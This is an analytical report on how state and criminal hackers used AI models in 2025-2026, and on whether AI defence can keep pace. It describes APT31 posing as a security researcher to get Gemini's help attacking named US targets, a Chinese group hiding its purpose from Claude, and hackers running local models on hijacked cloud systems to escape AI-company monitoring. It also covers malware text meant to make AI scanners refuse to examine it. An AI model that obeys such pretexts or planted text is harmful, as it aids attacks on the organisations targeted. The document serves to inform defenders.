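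APT31 told Gemini that it was a security researcher trying out Hexstrike, a set of tools that lets an AI model operate hacking software. It then had Gemini analyse the results of tests against specific American targets, including ways to get past firewalls and run code on their machines, and plan further tests. This went beyond background research because Gemini was working on real weaknesses in named organisations. But GTIG did not say how many organisations APT31 targeted or whether it broke into any of them. Hultquist's word "experimentation" fits this evidence better than his statement that the group was scaling its operations.

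CyberScoop noted that GTIG had found no state group using Gemini to automate large parts of an attack, as the Chinese group had done with Claude. The reporter inferred that hackers might still be struggling to automate their attacks, or that they might, like the Chinese group, have been using another company's model.

Anthropic later reached a view similar to Hultquist's about the intrusion cycle. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) said that AI helping attackers at every stage was a more pronounced risk than AI developing exploits in large numbers, which many commentators focused on. The report measured uplift by how much faster, more widely and more deeply attackers could work.

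### Do criminals gain more than spies?

Hultquist also told CyberScoop that AI would, on average, help small criminal groups more than state hackers. He argued that agents can work quickly and attack many targets at once, but that this activity makes them easier to detect. Spies often want to stay in a network for months, and they lose their access if someone notices them. Extortionists have to reveal themselves eventually to demand money, so they only need to steal the data or lock the computers before defenders can stop them.

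Hultquist made the same argument in May 2026, after GTIG found a criminal group with an AI-built zero-day. In O'Brien's (2026) Associated Press story, *‘It’s here’*, he contrasted criminals with government spies, who usually work slowly and quietly. He said criminals were among those with the most to gain from AI's "tremendous capability for speed", and described extortion as "a race between you and them".

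Small gangs also gain more because they start with fewer people. If one operator can do the work of ten, an intelligence service can save money or attack more targets, but a gang of two can attempt attacks that were previously beyond it. The gang would still need a system like the one built for the Claude campaign, which took a lot of work, but it may be able to buy one. GTIG found that the criminal market for AI tools had matured in 2025, with subscriptions and free versions with advertisements. Some sellers exaggerated their products. Xanthorox, for example, was presented as a custom-built AI for hacking but ran on commercial models, including Gemini.

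Hultquist had little evidence for his argument in February. GTIG wrote that month that criminals had made no breakthroughs in developing AI tools, and the two most striking cases, PROMPTSTEAL and the Claude campaign, were both espionage. Better evidence came in September, when CyberInsider reported that a criminal had used agents to build and launch a large credential theft operation in under six hours.

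The argument also depends on agents being noisy. The security blog mbgsec (2025) said that the hackers in the Claude campaign had gained a lot from AI but had been very noisy. However, Anthropic detected the campaign from sustained activity on its own service, and did not report whether any victim had noticed. Heavy use of an American company's model may therefore attract that company's attention, but the campaign doesn't show that the agents were conspicuous inside the victims' networks. Spies can also give themselves away to an AI company with a single prompt. The Iranian group TEMP.Zagros gave Gemini a script containing its control server's address and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the group's campaign.

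Spies could avoid this by running a model on their own machines. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would have expected a Chinese state group to do so. She suggested that the hackers used Claude because they wanted Washington to notice. But they took care to hide their purpose from Claude, which makes that explanation less likely. Perhaps Claude was better than any model they could run themselves. If so, that reason may not last, since the UK AI Security Institute has estimated that open models catch up with the leading ones in four to eight months.

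A spy could have an agent inside a victim's network wait for hours between steps, which would give up much of the agent's speed but still save labour. Spies can also use agents for the break-in alone. Anthropic found signs that the Chinese group had handed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

Some spies want to work on a larger scale as well as avoid detection. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reported that a Chinese intelligence office monitoring religious affairs had gone from many teams of analysts to a single office with an AI assistant. In Mali, a consultant for the security authorities used Claude to build a system that collects data from mobile phone companies and compiles files on people. Iran's APT42 had tried to build a similar tool with Gemini in 2025, to answer plain-language questions about a collection of personal data, such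 as who owned a phone number or where someone had travelled.

Hultquist's argument does not apply to analysing data that an agency already holds, because that work does not risk detection in anyone's network. His argument is strongest for spies who need to stay hidden after breaking in, but even some state hackers now seem to want more speed and scale. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports GTIG's September finding that criminals and state-sponsored hackers were increasingly using AI to automate their attacks and carry them out on a larger scale.

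## AI-built exploits, autonomous attacks and the case for AI defence

On 11 May 2026, GTIG reported that hackers had a zero-day exploit that it believed they had developed with AI, the first such case it had found. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Sixteen months earlier, GTIG had found no new capabilities among hackers using Gemini. The hackers with the zero-day were criminals, which fits Hultquist's argument that criminals gain more from AI than spies do.

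### The first AI-built zero-day

Several criminals were planning to attack many organisations at once through a flaw in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems from a web browser. The flaw let them skip two-factor authentication, the second check that many services require after a password, but they still needed a working username and password. According to The Next Web, a technology news site, Google said the criminals had "a strong record of high-profile incidents and mass exploitation".

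Like the script's explanatory notes and made-up severity score, the type of flaw points to AI. The tool's developer had written an exception into the login code that contradicted the code's purpose. Security scanners tend to miss this kind of mistake because they mostly look for crashes and dangerous inputs, but an LLM can read the code and detect that two parts conflict.

GTIG believed that AI had helped both to find the flaw and to exploit it. The evidence is stronger for the exploit. Notes and a fake score suggest that a model wrote the script, but human reviewers also find flaws of this kind, so a person could have found this one and then asked a chatbot for the code.

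GTIG did not explain why it thought the criminals had used a model other than Gemini. Google can search its Gemini records for similar requests, and finding none would be reasonable evidence that they had, though outsiders can't repeat the search.

It is also uncertain whether Google stopped the attack. GTIG told the tool's developer about the flaw and wrote that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use. The Next Web reported as fact that Google had prevented it. The made-up score would not have stopped the exploit from running, but nobody knows whether the attack would have worked on the scale the criminals wanted.

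Hultquist called the case the "tip of the iceberg". He is probably right that there were others, because GTIG recognised this one from the model's notes, which the criminals had left in the script. Anyone more careful would have deleted them, leaving an ordinary-looking zero-day with no sign of AI. The case doesn't show how many others there were.

### What Chinese and North Korean hackers were looking for

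State hackers were also interested in using AI to find software flaws. GTIG reported in May that UNC2814, a Chinese group, had told Gemini to act as a security expert and look for flaws in TP-Link router software. Other hackers experimented with giving a model more than 85,000 past cases from a Chinese bug-reporting platform, so that it would review code more like an experienced researcher.

The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse publicly known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. GTIG judged that the group would have found it impractical to manage so many exploits without AI. This is stronger evidence of uplift than GTIG had for most uses of Gemini in 2024, because people would struggle to do that much work themselves. But GTIG did not link the prompts to any break-in.

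A suspected Chinese hacker used AI agents against a Japanese technology company and a large East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents looked for weaknesses and checked them with little human oversight. GTIG did not say whether the hacker broke into either one.

### A mass theft in under six hours

By September, GTIG had a case of a successful attack carried out mostly by AI agents. A criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used them as a base for stealing login details from others. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the agents fixed technical problems without an operator, and that their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own addresses. The criminal planned, built and ran the operation in under six hours and collected thousands of login details.

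CyberInsider reported that GTIG's researchers considered the agents' speed and independence important but did not think the hacking techniques were new. The six-hour figure would be more informative with an estimate of how long people need for the same job, but a company whose security staff work office hours could miss an entire operation of that length overnight. Hultquist told reporters that criminals "will gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to".

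According to Woollacott, Hultquist also said it was fair to assume that every hacking group now used AI to some extent and had benefited from it. It is sensible to assume that they all use AI, since more than a billion people do and a hacking group that never did would be unusual by now. The claim that every group has benefited is harder to support, because GTIG rarely knows what the hackers would have achieved without AI. However, Hultquist did not say how large the benefit was, so a better-translated phishing email would count.

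State hackers had made less progress with agents than this criminal. A group with suspected links to China used Gemini to design a system that would carry out the early steps of an intrusion by itself. The group never finished it, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved.

Another Chinese group, UNC6508, appears to have put openly available models on cloud systems it had broken into. SiliconANGLE notes that this keeps AI companies from monitoring the group's prompts. The victims also pay for the computing. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, reported that hackers who hijacked companies' cloud accounts to run AI had cost some victims more than $100,000 in a day, and up to $1 million in total.

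### From patch to attack without a person

In November, GTIG described exploit_agent, a system it had found on a server the hackers had left exposed. The system monitored popular web applications for security patches, worked out which flaw each patch fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it automatically. It used several AI models, including some running locally. GTIG said this was the first time it had seen hackers automate both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop".

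The server also held data stolen from victims that seemed to include French media, entertainment and education websites. Comments in the files were in Russian, and the system was labelled a "pilot" in one of them. GTIG did not name a group or a state, so the comments are not evidence that the Russian government has such a system. The language probably doesn't prove that the author was Russian either, since people in many countries speak it.

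Matthews reported that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the same server held scripts for guessing passwords and keeping access to hacked websites. The hackers could have used those scripts to steal some or all of the data, so the stolen data does not show how many of the system's attacks succeeded.

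Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, wrote that no human was involved at any stage of the intrusion. But GTIG's claim, as both Otto and Markovic quote it, covers only finding and exploiting flaws, which is part of an intrusion. Google's statement that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" also went further than its own rating of the threat. Mancini (2026), in The Hill's *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’*, reported that Google's analysts put the threat at "Stage 5", where AI carries out several parts of an attack with at least one human operator involved.

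The size of the change from September depends on what GTIG had ruled out then. SiliconANGLE reported that GTIG had seen no fully autonomous attack pipelines in use against real targets. According to CyberInsider, GTIG had ruled out only pipelines that find and exploit zero-days. The November system used n-days, so it doesn't contradict the narrower version. Working from a patch is also easier than finding a zero-day, because the patch shows roughly where the flaw is.

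In GTIG's other November cases, people used agents for parts of an intrusion. Hackers had adapted several open-source tools that security testers use to check clients' defences. One hacker used such a tool during an intrusion in the American aerospace sector, and another scanned a wide range of organisations in Asia between late August and early October. On 13 November the FBI warned that hackers had been using a tool called ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare and other sectors.

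Suspected Chinese spies were among those experimenting with these tools. GTIG also found evidence that a China-linked group was building its own automated attack system, probably for espionage. GTIG had reported a similar attempt in September. The state-linked systems it has reported so far are less automated than exploit_agent.

### Old flaws or new ones?

In the statement accompanying the November report, Hultquist said that attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale", and that they weren't using groundbreaking methods. GTIG had reached a similar conclusion in January 2025, when it found hackers doing familiar work faster. But by late 2026, agents were doing some of the work that hackers in 2025 had done themselves after asking for help.

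GTIG had published figures that help to test his judgement in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), a study released on 30 September. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, and Otto reported the main numbers:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed in a month | 5,045 (January 2026) | 10,740 (August 2026) |
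| Newly disclosed flaws that hackers exploited | 127 (all of 2025) | 141 (January to August 2026) |
| Zero-days exploited in a month | 8 (2025 average) | 22 (August 2026) |

The first row is not necessarily bad news, because researchers and software companies also use AI to find flaws, and developers can fix a flaw once they know about it. Hackers exploited well under 1% of the flaws disclosed in those eight months. But defenders had to deal with almost 350 new flaws a day in August, and they couldn't know in advance which ones hackers would exploit. The flaws that AI finds also tend to be serious. Half of them allow remote code execution, where an attacker runs programs on someone else's computer from a distance, according to Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

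The number of flaws exploited per month rose by about two thirds. GTIG said hackers' rapid use of high-risk flaws had driven the increase "rather than a flood of new zero-days". In line with Hultquist's view, Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at GTIG, suggested to Greig that hackers might find it easier to have AI study patches than to search for unknown flaws.

The zero-day counts agree less well. Otto reported an average of 11 a month earlier in 2026, before the jump to 22 in August. If GTIG used the same method for all its counts, about 100 of the 141 exploited flaws were zero-days. The share was slightly higher in 2025, so known flaws did become more important, but most exploited flaws still had no patch at the time. A Google product post puts the average time between a patch and the first exploitation at minus seven days, meaning the attack often comes first. A few zero-days that hackers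 used for months before anyone noticed could lower that average considerably.

Hultquist can still be right, because he was talking about attacks and these figures count exploited flaws. A spy might use a zero-day against five chosen targets, while criminals use one old flaw against thousands of companies. GTIG's figures don't show how many victims each flaw had. They also can't show how much of the increase AI caused, since more people may have been looking for flaws or reporting exploitation.

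### Can defenders fix flaws faster than attackers use them?

Google argues that defenders can use AI to find software flaws before attackers do. Its agent Big Sleep searches for flaws, and CodeMender uses Gemini to write the fixes. In its May report, GTIG cited both as proof that AI can be a powerful tool for defenders.

Defenders have an advantage because a developer can check code before releasing it, when no attacker has seen it, and one correction protects every future user. For example, if AI helped criminals notice the contradiction in the login code behind the May zero-day, the tool's developers could have used AI to notice it too.

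The advantage shrinks once people are using the software. A patch protects only those who install it, and it shows everyone else where the flaw was. Riley described two flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing office printers, that hackers were already exploiting in late August. Within a day of disclosure, security researchers had used LLMs to produce working exploits. Four days after disclosure, hackers who had probably also used LLMs began a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations. They took control of one organisation's network within minutes. A company that installs patches once a month would have had little chance of patching in time.

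This is a problem for Google's optimistic case. Each flaw Big Sleep finds in released software means another patch for users to install and for systems like exploit_agent to analyse. Leaving the flaws alone would be worse, since attackers can find them too. But finding more flaws helps only if users install the fixes quickly, and many organisations are slow because a patch can break something they depend on.

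In November, Hultquist said that "we will have to embrace agentic defense" instead of relying on manual effort, "or we risk falling behind". If the main danger is old flaws that nobody has fixed, the most useful agents would be those that test and install patches, and isolate computers that can't be patched yet. CodeMender writes fixes, but a hospital or school still has to install them. Google sells a package for the wider job, so Hultquist was recommending something close to his employer's product. His reasoning is still sound, because people can't read 350 reports a day or respond overnight to an attack that takes minutes.

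However, defensive agents can also become targets. SiliconANGLE reported that some malware contained text probably meant to make AI security scanners refuse to examine it. The criminal group TeamPCP has attacked the software that companies use to build and run AI systems. Ronald Lewis of the security company Black Duck told Woollacott that defenders must now protect their AI agents as well as everything they protected before. An agent that can install software across a company's network would be very valuable to anyone who took control of it.

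GTIG wrote that attackers' AI agents "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. This supports Hultquist's point in February that agents are noisy, which had previously rested mostly on reasoning. Many AI-written exploits also fail. After developers patched two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, but defenders still had to find out which ones did. GTIG expects the tools to become quieter and better.
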